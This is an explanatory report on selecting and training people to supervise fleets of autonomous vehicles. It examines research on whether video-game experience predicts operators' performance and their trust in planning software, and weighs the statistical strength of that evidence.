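# Selecting and Training People to Supervise Networks of Autonomous Vehicles

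## The work of supervising many vehicles, and how a predictor is tested

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automation, watches it and intervenes, instead of steering the vehicles directly. This report covers automation that moves vehicles such as delivery drones, robot swarms and driverless taxis. One person can now supervise dozens of them, so selecting and training that person matters more than it did when every aircraft had its own pilot. Psychologists and engineers have looked for measurable traits that predict who will do the job well, including memory, spatial ability and personality. The most disputed possible predictor is experience with video games. Much of the dispute is about what the job involves and what can be concluded from a correlation.

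A simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives an idea of the work. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues put one person at one screen in charge of three uncrewed aircraft, one of them armed, and an uncrewed boat. The operator does not steer the vehicles, which search an area for moving targets. When a vehicle finds something, the operator gets an alert and has to label the find as hostile, friendly or unknown and give it a priority. The planning software keeps recalculating the schedule. When it has a plan expected to score 10% better than the current one, a button turns green and flashes. The operator then opens a second screen to compare the plans, and accepts the new one, changes it or keeps the old one. Chat messages arrive from a command centre with new priorities, permission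 to fire or a request for a status report. If no vehicle has observed a target for too long, it drops off the list of tracked targets, and the operator has to guess where it went and mark that area for a new search. The experimental sessions lasted ten minutes, with a new plan to consider every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

### Steering, supervising and tasking

"Operating uncrewed vehicles" can refer to three different jobs, which require different skills. The oldest is steering a single vehicle, which depends on coordination, quick correction and a feel for how the vehicle will respond.

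When an operator supervises several vehicles individually, each vehicle flies or drives itself, but the operator still decides what it should do next. The operator watches the group, picks the vehicle that needs attention, deals with it, and goes back to watching. *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) describes this cycle. It strains the operator's ability to divide attention and to remember the state of each vehicle when last checked.

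A vehicle network is a set of autonomous vehicles that share information and divide tasks under one operator or a small team. The operator no longer makes decisions about individual vehicles. In the MIT simulator, the operator decides only which tasks belong in the plan, and the vehicles' own computers assign them through a kind of auction. Each computer calculates how much a task would add to the score of its vehicle's plan and bids that amount, and the highest bidder gets the task. The rounds repeat until the assignments no longer conflict, which took less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks. The software planned searches only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path, so a remote corner could go unvisited until a person asked for it. The operator needs to judge where the planner will fall short and to understand that a vehicle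 busy in one place is not available in another.

The number of vehicles one person can handle depends on the task. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, ran a series of simulations with experienced military operators, using a model of three nested control loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable, the middle one keeps it on its route, and the outermost covers the mission itself, such as where to point the camera and what to report. When operators only had to watch for technical faults and departures from the route, with one status icon per aircraft on a map, they coped with 15 to 17 aircraft. When they had to run missions through the cameras, they could handle at most three, even with extra software aids. In one trial without those aids, ten operators each had to use three aircraft to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle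 and scan a shoreline, and seven gave up before the end.

The jobs also overlap in practice. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced pilots oversee simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 aircraft inspecting buildings in a city centre. The aircraft navigated on their own, but when one lost its satellite position, a pilot might fly it by hand to open space and then switch it back to automatic. So a supervisor may still have to steer occasionally, usually after something has gone wrong.

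US rules for small civil drones still bar one person from piloting more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations. A separate rule for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight was still under federal review in early December 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The state of the law is probably one reason so much of the evidence on supervisors comes from simulators.

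### What counts as doing it well

The obvious measure is the mission score, such as the area searched or the number of targets found or surfaces inspected. Pina and colleagues warn that this score is often not enough, because it measures the operator and the automation together and is little help in explaining why a mission went badly.

In the MIT experiment, Cummings and colleagues compared operators who worked with the planner, overruling it about 30% of the time, with a stand-in who accepted every plan. With the active operators, the vehicles found up to 50% more targets and covered up to 30% more ground. These figures come from the nine of 31 participants who reviewed the plans when prompted, as the instructions required. Those nine were also the best performers, so an average recruit would presumably add less. Even they did not improve the tracking of targets already found, which the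 software managed 79% to 99% of the time by itself, or the destruction of hostile targets, which followed fixed rules.

An operator's traits cannot predict a score that operators do not influence. A researcher who used tracking as the measure would correctly find that memory, attention and gaming make no difference to it, but would be wrong to conclude the same about the job.

An operator can miss a suspicious vehicle or report a harmless one. Flagging more vehicles tends to reduce misses but increase false alarms, so a measure of caution could predict good results on one type of error and bad results on the other.

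Reaction time is another common measure, and it can depend more on the display than on the person. In the first experiment by Porat and colleagues, five operators took an average of three minutes to notice that an aircraft had left its planned route. After the designers added an alert, the same operators took five seconds. Practice may have helped a little, since they used each new version of the display, but it is unlikely to explain such a large drop alone.

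An operator should also catch the automation's errors, but experimenters can score this only if the automation makes errors they know about. Pina and colleagues distinguish misuse (relying on automation when one should not) from disuse (rejecting automation that works). A trusting person will tend to avoid disuse but be prone to misuse. That person looks like an excellent operator when the planner is reliable, and the weakness shows only when the planner fails.

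An operator of a robot swarm can sometimes get a better result by pausing between commands than by acting at once, because the swarm moves by many local interactions and a second command can arrive before the first has taken full effect. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that pausing can help in a class of linear systems. People are poor at judging the best moment to act, so the paper also gives an algorithm that calculates it. If the result holds for working swarms, an employer who hires for fast reactions might be hiring people who interfere too soon. This is conjecture, since the proof doesn't cover differences between operators.

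Workload can be measured objectively or subjectively. Cummings and colleagues recorded the share of each session in which the operator was busy labelling targets, creating searches, approving launches, chatting or replanning. It averaged 44%, well below the 70% at which earlier research had found that performance can drop sharply. Time spent only watching did not count, so an operator studying the map closely was recorded as idle. Questionnaires capture that kind of effort, but they rely on self-reports.

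Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Xu and colleagues measured it by freezing the simulation, hiding the display and asking the pilots, for example, how many aircraft had stopped, why they had stopped, and how many more would probably stop within the next minute. Their results show how far the measures can part company as a fleet grows. (The totals in the second row are the averages per aircraft multiplied by the size of the fleet.)

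| | 5 aircraft | 10 aircraft | 15 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection points covered per aircraft | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of the aircraft's status (score) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated workload (10-point scale) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Going from 5 aircraft to 15 more than doubled the number of surfaces inspected, but the pilots' grasp of what their aircraft were doing fell by more than a quarter. Whether the larger fleet looks better therefore depends on whether the sessions are judged on output or safety. Awareness of the mission had mixed results. With more aircraft, pilots got better at naming the buildings where aircraft were at work (0.65 to 0.80) but worse at saying how many buildings had finished surfaces (0.85 to 0.58). The improvement may reflect guessing, because there were only five buildings and,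 with 15 aircraft in the air, "all of them" is often a good guess. There were only six pilots, and they differed widely from one another, so the exact figures should not be given much weight.

Pina and colleagues recommend taking at least one measure from each of five classes: mission outcome, the automation's behaviour, the operator's behaviour, the states behind the operator's behaviour (such as workload and fatigue), and how the operator and automation work together. When they reviewed their own laboratory's experiments, they found they had regularly recorded mission scores, reaction times and decision accuracy, but had neglected how operators divided their attention and how well they worked with the automation. Those experiments could have missed a trait that mattered mainly for dividing attention.

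### Picking people or teaching them

An employer who wants better supervisors can select different people or train the current ones. Selection is better suited to qualities that training would change slowly or not at all, and training to those that practice can improve.

*Annotated Bibliography (1990–2019)* (Torrence, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), a review of 88 documents for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes skills from abilities. Skills are proficiencies that people acquire through training and experience, such as reading a map or monitoring instruments. Abilities are enduring traits, such as long-term memory, with limited room for improvement. Abilities also limit which skills a person can acquire. Someone with good selective attention and a good memory may learn to maintain situation awareness more easily, and below some minimum level of ability the training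 may not work at all.

The distinction between skills and abilities is blurry, though. The same review lists hand-eye coordination among the important skills of drone pilots and, a page later, gives it as an example of an innate ability. Torrence and colleagues acknowledge the confusion in the literature and mostly keep each study's label. They care more about whether a quality can be measured objectively, and they point out that an employer can't tell from a test score alone how much of that quality is enough.

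Gaming experience is part of a person's history and fits neither category, though it might indicate a skill, an ability or something else.

### Criterion, validity and a worked example

To find out whether a test predicts performance, researchers need a criterion, the measure of job or task performance that the test should predict. Any of the measures above could serve, but the choice of measure, and when it is taken, can change which tests appear to predict performance. Torrence and colleagues found that research on uncrewed aircraft lacked suitable criteria. They also describe a study by Barron, Carretta and Rose, who followed the performance ratings of military pilots of uncrewed aircraft for three years. Certain aptitudes, such as perceptual speed, were associated with better ratings in the first year. No aptitude predicted performance across the three years, but the personality traits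 neuroticism and conscientiousness did.

The validity coefficient is the correlation between the selection measure and the criterion. Its absolute value runs from 0, where the test is useless, to 1, where it ranks people perfectly. *Guidance for the Interpretation of Validity Coefficients*, from the test publisher SHL, describes two ways to obtain one. In a concurrent study, researchers test people who already do the job and compare their scores with current ratings. In a predictive study, they test applicants and later measure the job performance of those hired. The predictive study takes longer but comes closer to answering the employer's question of how well applicants will perform. Both usually leave out people who were not selected, which tends to weaken the correlation. This problem is called range restriction, and Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) re-examined how to correct for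 it.

Validity coefficients tend to look disappointing. A test with a coefficient of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variance in performance (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09). In *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, Taylor and Russell (1939) thought such figures had made people needlessly pessimistic, and worked out what a coefficient means for the person doing the hiring.

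Take 100 applicants, 50 of whom would succeed as supervisors, and 20 vacancies. An employer who draws names from a hat will get about 10 good supervisors. An employer who hires the 20 best scorers on a test with a validity of 0.30 will get 13 or 14, a success rate of 67% instead of 50%. A perfect test would deliver 20. The gain depends heavily on how choosy the employer can be, as these figures from Taylor and Russell show for the case in which half of all applicants would succeed:

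| Validity coefficient | Hire the top 5% | Hire the top 20% | Hire the top 50% | Hire the top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 58% | 56% | 53% | 51% |
| 0.30 | 74% | 67% | 60% | 52% |
| 0.50 | 88% | 78% | 67% | 54% |

With few applicants per vacancy, even a good test hardly helps. With many, a mediocre one is worth having.

If 13 or 14 of the 50 capable people get jobs, 36 or 37 do not, so nearly half of the 80 people turned away would have succeeded. A test with a validity of 0.30 is useful to an employer with many applicants, but it gives little information about any one of them. The tables also classify people only as successes or failures. A vehicle supervisor's failure can result in anything from a late parcel to a collision, and the severity of the consequences determines whether a modest gain justifies the expense of testing. *Usefulness of Selection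 Devices*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of NASA, which spends heavily on selection because a critical error in space can be catastrophic, while simpler methods may be more cost-effective elsewhere.

Few employers start from nothing, so they also need to know a measure's incremental validity, which is what it adds to prediction once the other measures are already in use. For two predictors with validities r₁ and r₂ that correlate with each other at r₁₂, the best weighted combination has a validity R given by

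R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aptitude test has a validity of 0.40 and a question about gaming has a validity of 0.30. If the two are uncorrelated, their combined validity is 0.50, a real improvement on the test alone. If gamers also tend to do well on the aptitude test, so that the two correlate at 0.50, the combined validity is only 0.42, and the gaming question adds very little even though its own validity is still 0.30.

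### Four readings of "gamers do better"

If people with more gaming experience, meaning self-reported frequency, hours or skill of play, score higher in a simulator, there are several possible explanations. Gaming may build the skill, because years of tracking many moving objects under time pressure train an ability that carries over to supervising vehicles. Psychologists call this transfer. Or people who are already quick and good at spatial problems may choose games because they enjoy them, and would have supervised just as well without playing. A third factor, called a confounder, could also affect both. Young men, for instance, might play more and also do better at the task for reasons unrelated to play. Or gamers may simply be familiar with such interfaces. A map with icons, clickable commands and flashing alerts resembles a strategy game, so gamers start the session ahead of people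 who are still learning the controls.

These explanations lead to different decisions. If gaming builds the skill, games might be useful in training. If people who already have the ability tend to choose games, employers could use gaming experience to select trainees, but a direct test of the ability would probably work better, and a games course would waste trainees' time. If the third factor is sex or age, an employer who selects on gaming is partly selecting on that factor. If gamers are only more familiar with the interface, their advantage should wear off early in the job.

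Researchers need different kinds of study to tell these readings apart. To find out whether gaming builds the skill, they have to randomly assign people to play games or do something else for the same number of hours, so that ability and background balance out between the groups. To find out whether able people choose games, they would ideally measure ability before anyone starts playing and follow the same people for years. Comparing gamers and non-gamers with equal ability scores is easier, but if gaming raised that ability, equalising the scores removes a real effect of gaming along with the spurious one. Statistical control can also deal with third factors, but only those the researchers have measured.

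Familiarity with the interface is the easiest explanation to check. Researchers can let everyone practise until the scores level off, or replace the interface with one that resembles no game. If the gap closes, familiarity is the likely explanation, unless the task has become too easy for everyone. Few experiments allow that much practice. Participants in the MIT simulator had about half an hour of tutorial and practice before the first session that counted, so people used to similar interfaces could still have had an advantage.

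## Gaming experience and over-trust in the MIT vehicle-network experiments

Mary Cummings's laboratory at MIT ran a series of experiments on its vehicle-network simulator to study how a person and a planning program share scheduling. In several of them, the researchers also asked participants about video games. In 2010, people with gaming experience worked with the planner more readily than others and performed better. In 2013, frequent players appeared to trust the planner too much. The work that the planner leaves to the operator helps explain how both could be true.

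### What the planner decides and what the operator can change

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, describes a planner with two layers. A program on the ground keeps the list of tasks that the operator has approved, and the vehicles divide those tasks among themselves in the auction described earlier. Two vehicles can swap tasks without the operator's approval if the swap leaves the plan as good as before. If the link to the operator fails, the vehicles continue with the last approved plan.

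Only the operator can identify a target or approve a weapons launch. Operators influence the schedule less directly, and *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) lists four ways they can do so. They can create a search task for any part of the map. They can replan, which means opening the schedule comparison screen, whether or not the schedule then changes. On that screen, they can also change the planner's objectives, for instance when new orders make tracking more important than searching. Finally, they can drag a neglected task into the proposed schedule to see whether the planner can fit it in and how much that would worsen the rest of the schedule. In Clare's own experiment, 35% of participants wrote that they had wanted to assign tasks to particular vehicles themselves.

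In the 2010 experiment, the prompts came at fixed intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds. In the version Clare describes, a prompt came whenever a new schedule scored at least 5% better than the current one. Operators could also replan without a prompt, and typically replanned once or twice a minute.

The planner searches reasonably well but not optimally. In Clare's experiment, the system covered 56.2% of the area without human guidance. The 48 operators averaged 63.0%, and the best reached 85.0%. But operators can also reduce coverage, and 16 of their 96 missions ended below the unguided score.

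### How often to ask for a new plan

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, compared the three prompt intervals. Rapid replanning raised operators' workload and lowered system performance. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, reported that at least a third of the operators ignored the prompts. Operators who followed the prompts performed better and had a lower workload. Those with a low general opinion of uncrewed aircraft tended to do badly.

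Cummings and colleagues write that participants with gaming experience collaborated more with the planner, "which resulted in better performance". This causal claim is stronger than the design allows, because the researchers set the prompt intervals but did not control who had gaming experience or who cooperated with the planner. Operators who followed the prompts may have understood the task better.

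These are probably the same sessions described in the previous section, in which nine of 31 participants reviewed plans when prompted and got the best results. The prompt intervals and the pattern both match. If they are the same sessions, the two papers are a single piece of evidence about cooperative operators.

In the 2012 follow-up, Clare and colleagues gave 29 people a dial to set their own prompt interval, from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. Everyone had practised on the simulator without the dial. Each person ran three 15-minute sessions, one starting at each of the old intervals. People used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions but tended to stay near the starting value. The median interval over a session was 30 seconds for sessions that started at 30, and 93 seconds for those that started at 120.

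Operators found the fewest targets and did the least tracking in sessions that started with prompts 30 seconds apart. Yet they opened the comparison screen about equally often whatever the starting interval, so the extra prompts may have hurt performance by interrupting them, even when nobody acted on the prompts. The researchers asked about video games in this experiment too but reported no results for them, and it is unclear whether they looked for an effect and found none.

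These sessions were all short and fairly busy. In *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, Hart studied the same kind of network over long, quiet periods.

### A little gaming experience may be enough

An experiment published in 2014 compared assigning tasks to each vehicle with giving the whole group a task list to divide up. The task list led to better overall performance, which also declined less as the workload rose.

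Gaming experience also mattered for performance, but very little was needed to show a benefit. Familiarity with the interface, which a little play might provide, explains this more easily than the idea that games train the skill. If each extra hour of play strengthened an ability that supervisors use, heavy players should outperform occasional ones. However, an ability could also level off early, and people who never play may differ in other ways, such as how comfortable they are with computers.

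A low threshold makes gaming experience a poor way for an employer to rank applicants. If nearly all of them have played a little, asking about gaming can screen out only the few who have not. This is like hiring the top 90% of applicants, where Taylor and Russell's tables show that even a good test hardly helps. A short practice session might bring the few non-players up to the same level anyway, though nobody tested that in these experiments.

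The threshold also complicates any comparison of frequent players with everyone else, because the "non-gamer" group then includes occasional players, who may already have the full benefit.

### Telling people what to expect of the planner

Clare's interest in trust came from an earlier experiment in which 30 people flew two missions each. Clare sorted the 60 missions by how much of the area the vehicles searched and compared the best 11 with the worst 26. In the best missions, operators created more search tasks, replanned more often and spent less time on each replan. They were also less satisfied with the planner's schedules (p = 0.007). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

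Clare used satisfaction as a proxy for trust and suspected that good operators had realised early on that the planner needed help. But operators gave their ratings after the missions, so working closely with the planner could have lowered their satisfaction by showing them more of its mistakes. Testing whether trust affects performance required an experiment that changed operators' trust and measured how they then performed.

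Clare did this by priming, or giving people information beforehand to influence how they respond later. The experiment appears in full in Clare's thesis, and Clare, Cummings and Repenning published it in 2015 as *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*.

The 48 participants, 35 men and 13 women, were students and researchers at MIT with an average age of 23. After a tutorial on the simulator, a third of them read six comments from earlier users who called the planner fast, intuitive and smart. Another third read six comments from users who thought it made poor decisions and wished they could assign tasks themselves. All the comments were genuine. The remaining third, the control group, read no comments. Everyone then flew two 20-minute missions and rated their trust in the planner every two minutes on a scale from 1 to 7.

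Clare had also built a computer model of how trust, workload and performance affect one another. It predicted that operators who had read complaints would search 68.6% of the area, the control group 62.7%, and operators who had read praise 60.3%. Less trusting operators were expected to step in more often, and this planner performs better when they do.

During the missions, people who had read the praise rated their trust 15% higher than the control group and 24% higher than those who had read complaints. The complaints didn't lower trust significantly below the control group's level. A longer questionnaire at the end of the experiment found no significant difference between the three groups, so the effect of a page of comments had faded within about an hour.

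None of this changed how much ground the vehicles searched, which was practically the same in all three groups (p = 0.98). In 14 of the 96 missions, the operator made a dangerous error, either destroying a friendly target or breaking the rules on when to fire. People who had read complaints ran 11 of those 14 missions. That is about a third of their group's missions, compared with one in 21 for everyone else. They were also 61% and 46% slower to answer two of the chat messages than people who had read praise. Clare's preferred explanation is that they had less attention to spare and missed or misread an order.

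In the same experiment, Clare also tried to influence operators with an on-screen graph that compared each person's progress with a reference line. Half of them saw a low line and half saw a high one, which was supposed to push people to intervene more. The operators with the high line searched no more ground than the others, and 79% of them wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of those with the low line. One complained of having "to sit and watch".

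### What the frequent players did

Clare defined gamers as people who said they played computer or video games at least once a week, and 18 people met that definition. The other 30 played once a month or less. All but one of the gamers played action games, which Clare defined broadly to include real-time strategy, racing and sports games as well as shooters.

Across all 48 people, gaming frequency on a five-point scale correlated with these measures:

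| Measure | Correlation with gaming frequency | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the mission spent busy | −0.45 | below 0.001 |
| Time spent on each replan | −0.29 | 0.005 |
| Rating of how well the system should be doing | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Trust in the planner | 0.22 | 0.037 |
| Share of time that targets were tracked | 0.21 | 0.039 |
| Search tasks created | −0.19 | 0.062 |
| Area searched | 0.01 | 0.938 |

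Frequent gamers completed the same mission with less clicking and typing, which left them more time to watch. They also trusted the planner somewhat more and seem to have created fewer search tasks. Gaming made no difference to the area searched, which was the main score.

Gamers started their missions with more trust than non-gamers (p = 0.024), but their trust fell to the same level as the mission went on. Clare calls the initial difference a tendency to over-trust, which goes a little further than the evidence. Over-trust means relying on automation more than its reliability warrants. If gamers as a group had done so, they should have searched less ground than non-gamers, but they did not. Perhaps their speed made up for their complacency, but the result would look the same if their extra trust did no harm.

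The case for harm comes from splitting the gamers by what they had read. The five who had read complaints searched 66.0% of the area on average, and the six who had read praise searched 59.6%. The other seven had read nothing. The difference between the first two groups was 6.4 percentage points (p = 0.086), which appears in the published abstract as a relative improvement of 10%.

Gamers who had read complaints also replanned more often (p = 0.015) and created more search tasks (p = 0.036) than gamers who had read praise, but they were not significantly busier overall. They behaved much like the best operators in the earlier 30-person experiment. Among non-gamers, the comments changed trust but not behaviour. Clare suggests that gamers have learned to manipulate automated characters and vehicles to get what they want, and that the complaints reminded them to do so in this experiment.

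This could also reconcile the results with those of 2010. In that experiment, operators did well by responding to the planner's prompts, so a willingness to cooperate helped. To search more ground in the later one, they had to notice what the planner was neglecting and create search tasks without being asked. Someone who is comfortable with the planner might respond well to prompts but be slow to start looking for gaps and creating tasks.

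### How strong the evidence is

Clare randomly assigned the comments but only measured gaming experience, so the experiment can test whether comments change what gamers do, but not whether gaming makes people trusting. The comparisons between gamers and non-gamers did not adjust for sex or ability, and trusting computers could just as well lead people to play games.

Clare had not planned the gamer analysis, but added it after finding that gaming predicted how busy people were and noticing that chance had put more of the frequent players in the group with the low reference line. The original predictions about priming were for operators in general, and they failed. A difference found in one subgroup after the main result has failed is much weaker evidence than the same difference predicted in advance. The same search through background questions also produced correlations that would be weak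 grounds for screening applicants: people who watched more television found fewer targets (−0.30), and people who scored higher on a questionnaire about awareness of their own thinking searched less ground (−0.29).

More of the people shown the low reference line were gamers, and people shown that line also rated the system's performance higher and expected more of it. The reference line may therefore explain some of the link between gaming and high expectations. It is less likely to explain the link between gaming and trust, because it had no significant effect on trust.

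The p-values in the table are also too low. They match a sample of about 96 missions, but only 48 people took part, and each person's two missions are not independent. With a sample of 48, the correlation between gaming and trust has a p-value of about 0.14. This count is conservative, because two missions give more information about a person than one, but the finding is clearly fragile. The correlation with being less busy remains significant with either sample size.

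The same problem affects the 6.4-point difference, which comes from 22 missions flown by 11 people. Even if we treat all 22 missions as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 points worse to 14 points better for those who read complaints. Clare reports that the difference was significant (p = 0.046) among gamers who had the low reference line, but that comparison was between two groups of four people, with eight missions per group.

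It is also doubtful that the complaints lowered the gamers' trust. Before the missions, gamers who had read praise reported 23% more trust than gamers who had read nothing, and 19% more than those who had read complaints. The gamers who had read complaints therefore started out trusting the planner slightly more than the unprimed gamers did. During the missions they trusted it about 8% less than the unprimed gamers, but the difference was not significant. Neither primed group differed significantly from the unprimed gamers in the area they searched. The published abstract describes priming gamers "to lower their initial trust to a more appropriate level", but the clearest effect in the data is that praise raised it. The practical lesson might be to avoid overselling the planner to new operators.

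The non-gamers provide another reason for caution. Clare compared 15 who started with high trust with four who started with low trust, and found no significant difference in the area searched or in how often they intervened. With only four people in the low-trust group, the comparison could easily have missed a difference. Still, if high initial trust were harmful in itself, it is odd that it seemed to harm only gamers.

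The thesis and the 2015 article report on the same 48 people, so the article is not a replication. Clare called for a larger sample of gamers and non-gamers. A new experiment would need about 30 gamers who read praise and 30 who read complaints to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one observed. The true effect may be smaller, because effects found in small subgroups usually shrink when retested. The next section covers a later simulation with 101 people that also examined gamers' trust.

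### Hiring gamers and warning them

If the gamer result holds up, it matters for hiring because gamers would bring both a skill and a liability. Whether gaming experience predicts good supervision would then depend on what the employer needs. Frequency of play would be quite informative for an employer who needs operators with attention to spare, with a correlation of 0.45 in the right direction, but it wouldn't help one who cares about the area searched. All of these participants came from MIT, and the figures could differ among ordinary applicants, who probably vary more in ability.

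Over-trust that responds to instruction is a reason to train someone rather than reject them. Presenting six complaints on a page takes almost no effort, so even a small benefit would justify it if it did no harm. But most of the wrongly destroyed targets were in missions where operators had been shown the complaints. Clare found that the complaints had no significant effect on such errors among gamers, and suggested that gamers' spare attention may have protected them. But only five of the 14 missions with these errors involved gamers, far too few to show that the complaints are safe for them. An employer more worried about collisions than unsearched areas might reasonably leave the complaints out.

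The right amount of trust also depends on the planner. Clare's model predicts the best search results when initial trust is 25% to 50% on the model's scale. Below 25%, simulated operators intervene so often that they are busy more than 70% of the time and their interventions become less useful. Above 50%, they leave the planner's mistakes uncorrected. If the planner needed less help, the best level of trust would be higher, and teaching operators to be suspicious would make them waste effort on schedules that were already good.

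Because the effect wore off quickly, *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* proposes repeating the priming during missions as well as in training. A more specific warning might last longer. From the complaints, people learned that others disliked the planner, but an operator who knows that it tends to neglect remote corners can check them. Clare did not test such a warning, though the laboratory later ran an experiment on shortened training.

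## Gaming, sex and spatial ability in a 101-person simulation

Clare's evidence that gamers over-trust the planner came from 18 gamers at MIT. Lin, Wohleber and colleagues at the University of Central Florida used a larger sample and asked more detailed questions about games. They had 101 people each supervise several simulated uncrewed aircraft for 60 minutes (*Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*, 2015). *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) evidently describes the same experiment in full.

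The participants were 59 women and 42 men, all psychology students, with an average age of 19. After about an hour of training, they supervised four aircraft that flew themselves and sent back images to check. In the easier of the two main tasks, participants had 30 seconds to count the green diamonds among 19 to 26 symbols on an image. In the harder one, they had 20 seconds to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones and decide whether to authorise a strike. The tanks differed only slightly in width and barrel length, and the images were of poor quality. In both tasks, an automated aid recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time.

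Lin varied the workload by adding side tasks, such as answering chat questions and clicking on warning lights, so that some participants had about 6 events a minute and others about 14. Lin also varied the level of automation, meaning how much the aid could do without the person. Some participants had to accept or change the aid's recommendation before anything happened, while for others the recommendation took effect unless they overrode it in time.

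### What gaming predicted

Participants reported how many hours a week they played games in general, first-person shooters and other action games, and rated their own expertise at each. The table gives the correlations between these measures and performance. Correlations above about 0.20 or below about -0.20 are statistically significant.

| Gaming measure | Accuracy, diamonds | Accuracy, tanks | Agreement with the aid, tanks | Images ignored, tanks |
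|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games, hours | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| All games, expertise | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.18 |
| Shooters, hours | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Shooters, expertise | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.26 | −0.25 |
| Other action games, hours | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.23 |
| Other action games, expertise | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.33 | −0.29 |

Gaming predicted performance on the tank task but not on the diamond task. Self-rated expertise was a better predictor than hours of play, so an employer who asks applicants only how much they play would miss the better predictor. Applicants could exaggerate either their expertise or their hours.

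Lin suggests that games teach players to prioritize and to divide their attention among several parts of a screen. If so, gaming should have mattered more for people with 14 events a minute than for people with 6. Lin expected this too, but workload did not significantly change how much gaming mattered. The results would fit at least as well with gamers being better at telling similar shapes apart, though the experiment did not test this.

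The last three columns of the table also overlap. When the aid needed the participant's consent, an image that timed out counted both as a wrong answer and as a failure to follow the aid. Gamers would therefore look more accurate and more reliant on the aid even if they only got to more images in time.

### Trust, engagement and distress

Lin and colleagues report that gamers trusted the automation more in demanding conditions. This seems to refer mainly to how often they agreed with the aid on the tank task, because gamers' ratings of their trust hardly differed from other people's. Of 18 correlations between gaming and trust ratings, two were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The ratings were also not significantly related to how often people followed the aid.

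Most participants relied on the aid too little, and the gamers came closer to the right amount, so this agreement is not a second case of the over-trust reported at MIT. The aid was right 80% of the time, but the average participant agreed with it on only 72.9% of the tank images and was right on 75.7%. Someone who accepted every recommendation in time would have done better than the average participant.

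Participants completed a questionnaire before and after the session that measured engagement (energy and motivation for the task), distress (tension, low mood and lack of confidence) and worry. Lin and colleagues summarise gamers as more engaged, less distressed and less worried, but most of this difference existed before the session. For example, expertise in action games other than shooters correlated at −0.29 with distress beforehand. After the session, when people rated how they had felt during the last ten minutes, the correlation was −0.17 and no longer significant. By then, none of the six gaming measures significantly predicted distress or worry, though three still predicted engagement. Gamers may have been more confident about a task that looked like a game, which is weak evidence of how they would cope with a difficult shift.

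### Changing the aid's reliability

A predictor is more useful to an employer if it still works after the software changes. *Automation Reliability And Other Contextual Factors In Multi-Uav Operator Selection* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2016) compared a reliable aid with an unreliable one among tired operators. Gamers again reported less stress, but this time they relied less on the aid when it was unreliable. Distress was the most consistent predictor of accuracy, though it lowered accuracy only when the aid was unreliable. The links between personality and performance varied with the aid's reliability and the operator's sex.

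Together, the two experiments suggest that gamers may be better at judging how far to rely on an aid. They followed a fairly good aid more than other people did, and a poor aid less. This finding is more encouraging than the MIT result, but it comes from comparing two separate experiments that also differed in length and workload.

The follow-up gives much less support to the idea that gamers perform better. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 131 students worked for two hours with an aid that was right either 60% or 86.7% of the time. The tasks were again tanks and diamonds. Expertise in shooter games had predicted accuracy on the tank task in earlier work, so the analysis included it, along with sex. Together, the two explained less than 1% of the differences in accuracy on either task in the second hour.

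The correlation between expertise in shooters and accuracy on the tank task fell from 0.32 in the first experiment to at most 0.04 in the second. Chance could produce a drop that large, but not often. The second experiment was much quieter, with about two events a minute, and its analysis covered only the hour when people were likely to be tired. Perhaps gaming helps only in busier or shorter sessions. The first result may also have been partly luck. Either way, an employer whose supervisors work long, quiet shifts has little reason to ask applicants about their experience with shooters.

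### What remained of the sex difference

In the 101-person experiment, men got 79.5% of the tank images right and women 73.1%. Men and women did not differ significantly on the diamond task, or in how often they followed the aid or ignored images. Women were less engaged before and after the session and more distressed afterwards. They also had much less gaming experience and rated their expertise at 2.8 on average, compared with 5.1 for men.

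When Lin and colleagues controlled for gaming experience, none of the differences between men and women remained significant, but gaming still predicted accuracy when they controlled for sex. They conclude that gamers may have a particular aptitude for the work and that women show no disadvantage once gaming is taken into account.

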